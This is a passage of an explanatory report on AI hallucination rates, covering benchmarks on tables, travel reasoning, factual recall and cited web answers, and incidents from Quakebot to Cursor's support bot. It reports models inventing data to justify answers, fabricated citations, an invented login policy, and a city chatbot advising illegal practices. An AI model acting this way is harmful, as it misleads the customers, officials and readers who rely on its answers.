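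These percentages aren't directly comparable with the basketball counts because Kasner and Dušek judged faithfulness rather than real-world accuracy. They also had a category for other problems, including repetition and poor style, which may have raised the totals.

The number of errors differed greatly between tasks. The weather forecasts, which were the longest texts, averaged more than eight errors each. The Wikidata descriptions averaged only 0.11 statements that contradicted the data, but 1.01 that could not be checked against it. The models tended to add information that wasn't in the data when they had only a few simple facts to describe.

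The findings above are all about models from 2023. Dušek (2026) reports in *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs* that newer LLMs do better on the same kind of test, though results are worse in languages other than English.

### Newer models, from simple facts to messy tables

Turning a few given facts into a sentence is the easiest case, because the system has nothing to select or calculate. In the study of true and false inputs described earlier, Kochelka and colleagues gave models between one and nine facts per input and sorted their errors by kind. They relied on an LLM judge, Kimi K3, to check the full set. It found unsupported information in only 0.6% to 0.7% of outputs from the two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, and missing facts in 0.3% to 0.5%. For the three smallest models, it found unsupported information in 3.6% to 12.8% of outputs.

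A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, found unsupported information in 3.2% to 10.7% of the same outputs from the two largest models. Kimi's scores agreed much better with human annotators' scores, so its figures deserve more weight. But Kimi was somewhat more lenient than the annotators on the sample they both scored, so the true rate could be higher than 0.7%.

Finding something worth saying in a table is harder. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025, too recent for the models to have seen in training. Each model wrote one-sentence statements about a table, such as who came first or how many items met some condition. Annotators then checked 250 statements per model from each of three sets: an older public set of mostly sports tables, new tables with the same mix of subjects, and new tables divided more evenly between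 sport, politics, culture and other subjects. Annotators sometimes used "incorrect" and "misleading" interchangeably, so the results table combines the two.

| Model | Older tables | New tables, same mix | New tables, balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 34% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 36% | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 36% | 24% | 32% |

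About a quarter to two fifths of the statements were wrong or misleading. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only *Bird*'s awards. Another wrote that Myanmar had the second-highest number of people missing after an earthquake, and that this number was "equal to the total across all countries affected".

The models made fewer errors on new tables than on old ones, even though they might have memorised the old ones. Onderková and colleagues partly attribute this to the kinds of statements the models wrote. On the old tables, the models wrote statements that needed counting, such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%". On the new ones, they tended to write simple statements, such as "France is in qualifying group D". A system can therefore lower its error rate by writing simpler reports, so a buyer who compares two systems on error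 rate alone might choose the less informative one.

Reports also contain figures that the system has to calculate. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, tested eight models on 800 travel problems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The problems included adding up the price of a group's train tickets and finding which restaurants were open at a certain time. The models received each problem both in a single prompt with the data and at the end of a conversation with a travel assistant that had already looked up the same records.

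With a single prompt, most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored just over 0.70 because it often tried to write a program instead of answering. These scores aren't exactly the share of correct answers. For distances and train intervals, near misses got partial credit, such as half a point for an answer that was off by five minutes. For restaurants, the score was the share of listed restaurants that were open, so leaving out an open restaurant wasn't penalized.

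Scores were substantially lower in conversation, and the drop was statistically significant even for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, a traveller wanted the last train that would reach London before sunset, which the prompt gave as 19:57. Given a single prompt, the model correctly chose the 17:59. In conversation, it chose the 19:59 and gave the arrival time as 21:27, which was after even the incorrect sunset time it gave, 21:20.

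Kartáč and colleagues changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find what lowered the scores. Merging the traveller's messages into one request raised the scores, and spreading the single prompt over several turns lowered them. Telling the models to act as assistants also hurt about half of them. In conversation, the models gave shorter answers and often stated a result before working it out, then sometimes made up data to justify it. Some reversed a rule, such as by charging a passenger with a 20% discount only 20% of the fare. A chatbot that answers questions about a customer's account resembles these conversations. A program that sends a table to a model and prints the result is closer to the single prompt, so it should avoid some of this loss.

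None of the models had a calculator or similar tool for these problems. The researchers suggest that models that reason at length before answering could help, but consider them too slow and expensive for live conversation.

A model can also misread data and still give the right answer. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) examines how often models with between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) misquote a table while working on a question. Misquotations were common in all the table formats tested, though larger models in the same family made fewer. Special training on tables improved the models' answers but did little to reduce the misquotations. A misquoted figure did not always change the final answer. When it didn't, the answer would still earn full marks in a question-answering test, but the wrong figure might be printed in a report.

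*Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) found that when a table has separate rows for men, women and the total, models often add up all three, which counts everyone twice. Tables may also contain errors. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), three LLMs that could run code answered questions about faulty tables. Their accuracy was 39 to 59 percentage points higher when the researchers had repaired the tables than when they had only marked where the errors were. An organisation with untidy records may gain more from cleaning them than from buying a better model.

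The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer of these errors than the models named here, since newer and larger models generally did better in these studies. Even so, these rates may not apply to a bank's or hospital's reports, because they come from Wikipedia tables, train times and local facts rather than company accounts or patient records. Most of the counts also exclude omissions, which caused most of the severe errors in the medical research described earlier.

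### From one statement to a whole report

A low error rate per statement can still mean a high rate per report. Suppose that each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong and that a report contains 40 statements, each independent of the others. The chance that a given statement is right is 0.99, so the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.67. About a third of the reports will therefore contain at least one error. In general, for an error rate *p* and *n* statements,

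share of reports with an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Error rate per statement | 10 statements | 40 statements | 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

If a service published 5,000 reports a day, each containing 40 statements, and each statement had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 1,650 reports a day would contain at least one error. To keep 99% of its reports free of errors, the service would need an error rate of about one statement in 4,000.

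The same formula helps reconcile FreshTab's results with those of Kasner and Dušek. On the new tables, between 24% and 38% of individual statements were incorrect or misleading. A report of five statements with these error rates would contain at least one error 74% to 91% of the time, close to the rates that Kasner and Dušek found for whole texts. Newer models can therefore look much better than older ones simply because a study counts errors by the sentence instead of by the report.

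Errors are rarely independent, however. In the passage about the Grizzlies and the Suns, one false idea about the first half produced four errors. Suppose the 40 statements fall into ten groups of four, and the statements in each group are either all correct or all wrong. At the same error rate of 1% per statement, only about 10% of reports would contain errors, but each of those would contain at least four.

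Rule-based systems can put errors in more reports than the formula predicts. If a faulty rule gets one of the 40 statements in every report wrong, the error rate per statement is 2.5%. Independent errors at that rate would affect 64% of reports, but the faulty rule affects all of them.

### No errors, or no more than a person makes?

Some people hold that generated reports should contain no errors at all. Thomson and colleagues cite an industry panel at an NLG conference that stressed that even rare errors can make users lose trust in a system and stop using it. They add that users might forgive a machine less readily than a person. Reiter (2024), in *In 2019 LM output was fluent but not trustworthy*, accepted that LLMs were making fewer mistakes than before, but argued that people still had to check and edit the models' reports wherever accuracy was essential. Onderková wrote in 2026 that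 high-stakes fields still rely on rules and templates because LLMs are not faithful enough to the data.

This evidence is about what users and developers will tolerate, and most of it comes from professional experience rather than measurement. It still shows that the demand isn't purely theoretical. A well-tested rule-based system can already come close to meeting that demand for simple content.

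Thomson and colleagues take a more lenient view of complex reports. They think it is reasonable to require that a system make no more mistakes than people do, but not that it never mislead anyone, because human writers also draw wrong conclusions from data and misuse vague words such as "significant". Their count of journalists' errors supports this view, since a rule against all errors would have blocked most of the human reports from publication. A strict rule might also result in systems that stick to statements like the one about France's qualifying group.

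But even if a system made the same number of errors as people do on average, its reports would not be equally safe, because people and machines make different mistakes. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections to newspaper articles and found typical human slips, such as wrong units and Japanese words typed with the wrong characters. Tests designed for LLM hallucinations don't focus on these slips. An editor used to catching typing slips, in turn, may not expect a fluent sentence about a match that never took place.

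Averages also don't show how much each error matters. In basketball, a player who reaches ten or more in two categories, such as points and rebounds, has a "double-double", a mark of a good all-round game. Thomson and colleagues point out that if a player with 20 points had nine rebounds, reporting ten would be worse than reporting eight, although both are wrong by one, because ten would falsely give the player a double-double.

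The two standards suit different parts of a report. More than half of the journalists' errors were wrong numbers, and software that copies a figure directly from the database will not turn 34 into 43. A publisher can therefore reasonably expect software to do better than people on copied figures and simple sums, with no errors beyond those in the source data. Even people who know the sport disagree about whether words such as "desperate" are wrong, so the performance of good human writers is a more realistic standard for word choice.

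## How often do chatbots give wrong answers to factual questions?

In tests published in 2026, leading models' error rates ranged from under 1% to well over 50%. Much of the difference comes from where the model has to get the fact. Models rarely make mistakes when they only have to read a fact from their prompt. They do much worse when they have to recall an obscure fact from training or report exactly what a source contains. Researchers also divide the errors by different totals, so two "hallucination rates" may not be comparable.

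### Answering from memory

A chatbot without documents or web access can use only what its model learned in training. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how well models do this with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions. The original version had 6,000 questions, written by an LLM-based program from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in fields such as business, health and law (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*).

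In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of its test, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and revising any that were ambiguous or mistaken (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Each model now answers 3,000 questions once, in its own words and without tools such as web search, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm keeps these questions private. Models do about equally well on a public set, with an average difference of 0.2 points across 86 models, so they probably haven't just memorised the published questions.

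The firm's hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. It gave wrong answers to 20% of all the questions, and 25% of the 80 answers it gave were wrong. All three percentages are correct, but the 50% hallucination rate doesn't mean that the model is wrong half the time.

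This formula can give a hallucination rate much higher than the share of questions a model gets wrong. In the SimpleQA results described earlier, o4-mini got 77% of the questions wrong but had a hallucination rate of 97%. GPT-5-mini got 21% wrong and had a rate of 25%.

The next table gives results from autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports the results for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the result for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some entries are calculated from the firm's net score, which is the share of questions a model got right minus the share it got wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. Astra's accuracy ranked second to Fable's, which puts it between 65% and 79%. The last column counts partly right answers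 as declined.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% | 14–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

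Out of 1,000 questions, Fable would get about 790 right and 120 wrong, while Carbon would get 580 right and about 46 wrong. Fable would therefore give about 210 more right answers and 74 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could well be true for a pharmacy's chatbot, but perhaps not for one that helps people with crosswords.

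A hallucination rate can also rise while a model is improving. If the model in the worked example learned more facts and got 80 questions right, got 12 wrong and declined 8, its rate would rise from 50% to 60% even though it made eight fewer errors. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November. That increase alone doesn't show that the newer model gave more false answers.

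A low rate also doesn't mean that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. In March 2026, earlier LFM models of about that size got only 4% to 7% of the older questions right. Settings also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so a buyer would need to know which setting a supplier plans to use.

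These figures go out of date within months. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The best net score had reached 33 by March 2026 and is now 67, even though the questions have become harder. OpenAI's models guessed far less after one upgrade. On the older questions, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September.

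The questions are deliberately hard, so the error rates would be lower for most people's questions. For an organisation that gives its chatbot documents to work from, it is more useful to know how often a model makes something up when it lacks the answer than to know these error rates. The best models still differ more than tenfold in how often they do this.

### Reading an answer from the prompt

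Customer-service software often looks up the account or page that contains the answer and gives it to the chatbot. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested how well models read such information, using small simulated worlds. Software tracks the true state of each world, so it can mark the answers without a human or an LLM judge. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is false in that world.

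The largest set of questions concerns rooms laid out on a grid, with objects, doors and sometimes fire or flooding. A model receives a text description and answers 839 questions across 33 levels. Some questions only require reading, such as whether an object is present or a door is open. Others require remembering what was in an earlier room or predicting what will happen next. The results below are the percentages of wrong answers.

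| What the question requires | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the current description | 0.4% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Remembering earlier descriptions | 5.9% | 3.8% | 17.2% |
| Predicting causes and effects | 25.3% | 20.1% | 29.0% |
| Recognising that the answer is unknown | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Combining several of these | 2.7% | 4.6% | 11.3% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 5.9% | 12.6% |

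GPT-5.5 almost never misread the information it was given, but it got a quarter of the predictions wrong. In a bank, a reading question might be "What is my balance?" and a prediction question might be "What will my balance be if this payment goes out before my salary arrives?" A customer would probably think both were simple. The results fit the earlier evidence from travel problems, where models had the right records but applied discounts and timetables wrongly.

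An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on one type of question. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, was wrong on 9.3% of all questions but on 47.4% of the predictions. If an organisation's customers mostly ask "what if" questions, the overall rate will greatly understate how often they get wrong answers.

Letting a model reason before it answered had mixed effects. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cut reading errors from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised errors on predictions from 20.1% to 25.2%. Error rates also rose when Liu and colleagues replaced a plain list of objects with a map drawn in text characters, from 1.1% to 3.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 18.8% to 39.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Strong models seem to cope better with an awkward layout.

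Some of the game worlds contained notices that contradicted what the model could observe. Models consistently relied on the notice when they should have relied on the observation. An organisation's chatbot might encounter a similar conflict if a help page gave last year's fee and the customer's account showed this year's. It is uncertain whether models would make the same mistake there, because a help page looks more authoritative than a signpost in a game, but the result is a reason to test for it.

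The near-perfect scores for recognising unknown answers contrast with the AA-Omniscience results, where several leading models guessed at least half the time. One likely reason is that the grid questions allowed "can't determine" as an answer. The rooms were also small, which made missing information fairly easy to notice. In a more realistic part of the study, models read software work logs of 30,000 to 60,000 characters and had trouble judging when to abstain. Long customer histories and policy manuals are more like those logs than the small rooms.

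### Searching the web and citing sources

Web search gives a chatbot far more information than it can hold in memory, but the chatbot still has to find the right source and report it correctly. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HALLUHARD*, using conversations about law, academic research, medical guidelines and computer programming. They prepared 200 opening questions about programming and 250 about each of the other subjects, 950 in total, and had experts in each field review them. One legal question asks whether a witness may testify that a defendant planned to be out of town on the day of an assault.

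Another LLM played the user and asked the model two follow-up questions, one after the other, so each conversation had three answers. The model was instructed to cite a source for every factual claim. An LLM judge then broke the answers on law, research and medicine into claims, searched for the cited sources and read them, including any PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the judge could not find the source or the source did not support the claim.

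The second kind of failure is easy to miss. In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and wrote that the benchmark's questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time. A user who clicked on the link would find a genuine paper on the right subject and might well stop checking there.

For programming, the judge looked for software packages, functions and settings that don't exist. An answer with even one of these counted as a hallucination. The first three columns below therefore show percentages of claims, the fourth shows percentages of answers, and the average mixes the two.

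| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| The same, with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| The same, with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate to 30%, and no other tested model had a lower rate. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search, as did Opus on programming. The models date from late 2025, and Fan and colleagues found that newer and larger models hallucinated less, so the best models of late 2026 would probably have lower rates.

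When chatbots answer research questions, search greatly reduces invented sources but is less effective at making answers match their sources. Without search, 39% of Opus's claims had a faulty reference and 84% had content that the source did not support. With search, those figures were 7% and 30%. For GPT-5.2, search cut faulty references from 28% to 6%, but unsupported content only from 74% to 52%.

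Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results, so they often described papers they had not read in full. The two models also chose different sources, with Opus citing encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 citing research papers. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from citing pages that were easier to read.

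A hallucinated claim in this test isn't always false. If a model states a correct fact about a drug but attributes it to a guideline that doesn't mention it, the claim counts as a hallucination. The test is closer to a measure of faithfulness to sources than of real-world accuracy, so the share of claims that would misinform a reader must be lower than the table suggests. The judge is also imperfect, and on a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim.

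The test is too lenient for a company's purposes in another respect, because Fan and colleagues exclude retrieval errors from their definition of hallucination. Under that definition, a model that finds an irrelevant document and reports it accurately has not hallucinated. But a customer who asked about a fixed-rate account and received the terms of a variable-rate one would still have the wrong answer.

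#### What changes during a conversation

Hallucination rates rose as conversations about law, research and medicine went on. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, as models built on their own mistakes. In programming conversations, the rates fell because the requests became narrower. A user might first ask for a whole program and later ask for a fix to one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

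That contrast may help predict how a service chatbot will behave. A customer who moves from "Tell me about your mortgages" to "What is the fee on this one?" makes the chatbot's task easier, while one who keeps asking for more detail about the first answer risks having the chatbot build on any mistake in it.

Extra reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions from 46% with no reasoning to 29% with a little, 34% at the medium setting and 26% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% throughout. Both models cited more sources when they reasoned longer, with Opus going from 734 different references at the low setting to 1,073 at the high one. More detailed answers contain more claims that can be wrong, which may cancel out some of the benefit of reasoning.

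#### Obscure facts are worse than invented ones

Fan and colleagues also tested whether models guessed more on some topics than on others. They wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that did not exist and others about real but little-known ones, such as paintings by minor artists in local galleries. The topic made little difference, but models were more likely to abstain when the item was fictitious and more likely to hallucinate when it was real but obscure.

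The researchers attribute this to the training text, which contains no trace of an invented title but a few traces of an obscure real one. The model therefore has some chance of guessing correctly about the real title, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring rules reward guessing. If this is right, asking a chatbot about a made-up product is a poor test of its honesty. Asking about a discontinued savings account that a few old web pages mention would be a better test.

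### Why the figures differ, and which apply to customer service

Models of the same generation can have error rates from around 1% to 65%, depending mostly on how hard the questions are. Fan and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-5, with reasoning and web search, answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. That is close to the maximum possible score, because an estimated 3% of the test's questions or answers are faulty. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had hallucination rates of around 1% even without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning but no search had a hallucination rate of 65%.

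The error rate also depends on what is counted, as it does for generated reports. In the sample that people checked for HalluHard, each answer contained about 12 claims, so the share of answers with an error can be far higher than the share of wrong claims. A supplier that advertises "99% accuracy" should be able to say whether it means claims or answers.

None of these tests closely matches a chatbot that answers customers' questions about one company's products. That task should be easier than HalluHard, because customers usually want a short answer and the company can supply the relevant documents, so the chatbot doesn't have to rely on the whole web. But a company's own fees and rules are much like the obscure facts that models tend to guess, and a customer may not know enough to spot a mistake.

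HalluHard's medical questions are probably the ones most like questions about company policy, because their answers depend on the exact wording of official guidelines. On these questions, 29% of Opus's claims failed even when it could search the web. A company could avoid some failures like these by giving the model the full text of its policies in a form it can read.

Suppose the software finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model misreports that passage 1% of the time. Those errors make up 0.9% of all answers. For the other 10% of questions, the model doesn't have the answer, so the error rate depends on how often it guesses. The AA-Omniscience rates are a rough guide to that.

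| Share of unanswerable questions on which the model guesses wrongly | Wrong answers after failed searches | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, as for Gemini 4 Argon | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 11%, as for Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 50%, as for Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 59%, as for GPT-6.2 Astra | 5.9% | 6.8% |

The 90% and the 1% are invented, and telling the model to answer only from the documents would probably reduce the guessing. But the calculation shows why a model's hallucination rate can matter even to a company that never wants it to answer from memory. With the less cautious models, most wrong answers come from the small share of questions for which the search failed. For those models, halving the failed searches would prevent more wrong answers than eliminating every misreading.

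Two tests simulate customer service. In τ³-Banking, a model has to search a large, disorganised collection of a financial company's documents and then take several steps to handle a customer's request. In τ²-Bench Telecom, it handles technical support calls in which the customer also has to do things, such as change a phone setting. Both are more realistic than a quiz about facts, but they measure whether the model resolves the problem, not whether everything it tells the customer is true. A chatbot could cancel a card correctly and still give the wrong delivery date for the new one.

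Which? and LITRG found errors in GOV.UK Chat, a real service, but their findings can't be used to calculate an error rate. Both organisations know the tax system well and reported the answers they thought readers should know about. Calculating a rate would require checking every answer to a sample of questions the public actually asks.

These figures also largely exclude omissions. AA-Omniscience has a category for partly right answers but groups them with the questions a model declined, so they lower the hallucination rate instead of raising it. HalluHard checks only the claims a model makes. Yet a newer version of a model can omit more than the previous one. On a test of questions about software code, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A company that upgraded its chatbot and monitored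 only false statements would not notice such a change.

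## What has happened when organisations relied on the output?

Tests can measure how often a system makes false statements, but not what happens when people rely on those statements. Six well-documented incidents between 2017 and 2026 had consequences ranging from a deleted news story to a misconduct investigation of a former police chief. Only the earliest involved a rule-based system.

### The Los Angeles Times earthquake story, 2017

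The *Los Angeles Times* has a program called Quakebot that writes stories about earthquakes from alerts sent by the US Geological Survey. On 21 June 2017, Quakebot reported that a magnitude 6.8 earthquake had struck near Santa Barbara, California, but that earthquake had happened in 1925.

Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting the recorded location of the old earthquake. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* explains that the agency's notification software changed the year to 2025 and sent an alert at 4:49 p.m. Quakebot's story was based on the alert, so the error was in the data. But the alert was dated eight years in the future, and a simple rule rejecting future dates could have stopped the story.

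Millions of people should have felt an earthquake of that size, and Anchorage Daily News (2017) reports that people wondered why nobody was tweeting about it. They couldn't find it on the USGS website, where it never appeared, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017). CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* recounts that the newspaper that ran the story quickly retracted it and tweeted that the alert was incorrect. The USGS promised to modify its software.

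It is unclear whether anyone at the newspaper checked the story before it was published. A spokesperson told iMediaEthics (2017) that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication, but Gizmodo's *Robot Journalist Accidentally Reports on Earthquake from 1925* describes the article as automatically published. The spokesperson also said that the posts rely only on the USGS. An editor who compared the story only with the USGS alert would have found no discrepancy. The alerts carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them.

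### Apple's summaries of news alerts, 2024–2025

Apple offered owners of its latest iPhones an optional feature that used an LLM to summarise their notifications. In December 2024, some users received a summary with the BBC's logo that falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts with the same logo. One stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet been played, and the other that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

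The feature also shortened a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", according to the software developer Simon Willison (2024). The original headline was accurate, but the summary left out the word "warrant" and so reported an arrest that had not happened. Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, no editor at the BBC or Apple could have seen the wording before the reader did.

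The BBC complained in December, and Apple did not respond until January. It then promised an update to clarify that AI had produced the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, but critics said this did not go far enough. In mid-January, about a month after the Mangione error became public, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It told Silicon Republic (2025) that it was working on improvements and would restore the summaries in a future update.

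### Deloitte's report for the Australian government, 2025

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the report on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that the A$440,000 report cited three academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

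According to Accounting Times, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, knew the field well enough to notice that the report attributed invented work to his colleagues. He alerted the media. In one email released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a deputy secretary asked Deloitte to respond to the allegations by the end of the day. In another, the department asked for every reference to be checked and for a personal assurance that Deloitte would verify the corrected report before handing it over.

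The corrected version appeared on 3 October, 13 weeks after the original. It omitted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of its fee. An LLM very likely invented the references, since models are known for doing this, but Newsday (2025) called them only "apparent AI-generated errors".

### A football match invented by Copilot, 2025–2026

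West Midlands Police had to advise a safety group at Birmingham City Council on whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. The force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The force later told the safety group in a report that Maccabi's last UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

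In a letter to MPs, the chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), traces the error through the force. The intelligence manager ran the search on 5 September and emailed the results that day to the commander planning the operation, who noted them in the plan. The manager also briefed senior officers on the results on 17 September. The match still appeared in the report dated 23 October, seven weeks after the search, although checking West Ham's past fixtures would have disproved the claim.

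The error became public on 1 December, when MPs asked Guildford about the match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He learned of the Copilot search three days later and apologised. The Home Affairs Committee's report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), concludes that he did not intentionally mislead the MPs, because staff had not told him about the Copilot search. It criticises his lack of curiosity and the force's failure to make basic checks. The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

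The safety group banned the visiting fans, but the ban can't simply be blamed on the invented match. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke (2026), found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that the group had decided on the ban on 16 October, before it received the report. It reconsidered the ban on 24 October, when it had the false report. Cooke thought the inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended a ban.

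The report also contained errors with no obvious link to AI. It stated that 5,000 officers had policed Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that the 5,000 figure came from their remarks about a different match in Paris. Cooke attributed the force's exaggerated picture of the Maccabi fans partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. This bias can also make officers who expect trouble less likely to question a chatbot's answer that seems to confirm it. The MPs later saw evidence that Copilot had supplied some of the false claims about Amsterdam too.

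Guildford retired in January 2026. His acting successor suspended the use of Copilot and announced training, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reports that the suspension was still in force in March. In August, the IOPC (2026), the independent body that investigates police conduct in England and Wales, said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

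### New York City's business adviser, 2023–2026

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to advise business owners. At a panel discussion, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, mentioned Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds, and added, "That can't happen to government", according to The Markup (2024).

In 2024, journalists from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot. According to VICE, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of workers' tips. Both practices are illegal in New York.

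The city left the chatbot online after the journalists published their findings. According to TechRadar, the mayor at the time, Eric Adams, defended it and argued that improvements would make it the best chatbot. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced its end in January 2026, almost 22 months after The Markup had reported that it was still giving false advice. The Markup (2026) reported that the city had no date for taking it down at that point. Individual answers may have improved in the meantime.

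City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" while discussing waste in a city with a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at about $500,000, or 0.004% of the gap, and acknowledged that ending it would not close the gap. The chatbot's errors had been public for most of two years before Mamdani, a new mayor looking for savings, acted on them.

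### Cursor's invented login policy, 2025

Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding assistant Cursor, used a bot named "Sam" to answer support emails. In April 2025, some customers found that switching between devices logged them out. When one asked why, Sam replied that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Anysphere had no such policy, but the answer was believable because many software companies limit the number of devices.

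The customer posted about the reply on the forums Reddit and Hacker News, where people believed the policy was real and some threatened to cancel. Fortune reports that the company's co-founder Michael Truell corrected the mistake on Reddit within the week. The company also investigated whether a security update had caused the logouts, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. It is hard to tell how much business Cursor lost, because although that headline mentions cancellations, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says only that the incident "reportedly" led to them.

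In April 2026, Facebook's AI support agent gave a customer a made-up ticket number, according to CX Foundation (2026).

### What caused the errors, and who found them

| Incident | Origin of the error | Who questioned it | Time until correction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Wrong date in the source data | People who had felt no earthquake | Short; the story was quickly retracted |
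| Apple | Model distorted news alerts | The BBC and other readers | About a month after the first complaint |
| Deloitte | Invented references and quotation | An academic | 13 weeks |
| West Midlands Police | Invented match | MPs, among others | At least 12 weeks |
| MyCity | False legal advice, cause unclear | Journalists | Still online almost two years after exposure |
| Cursor | Invented policy | Customers | Days |

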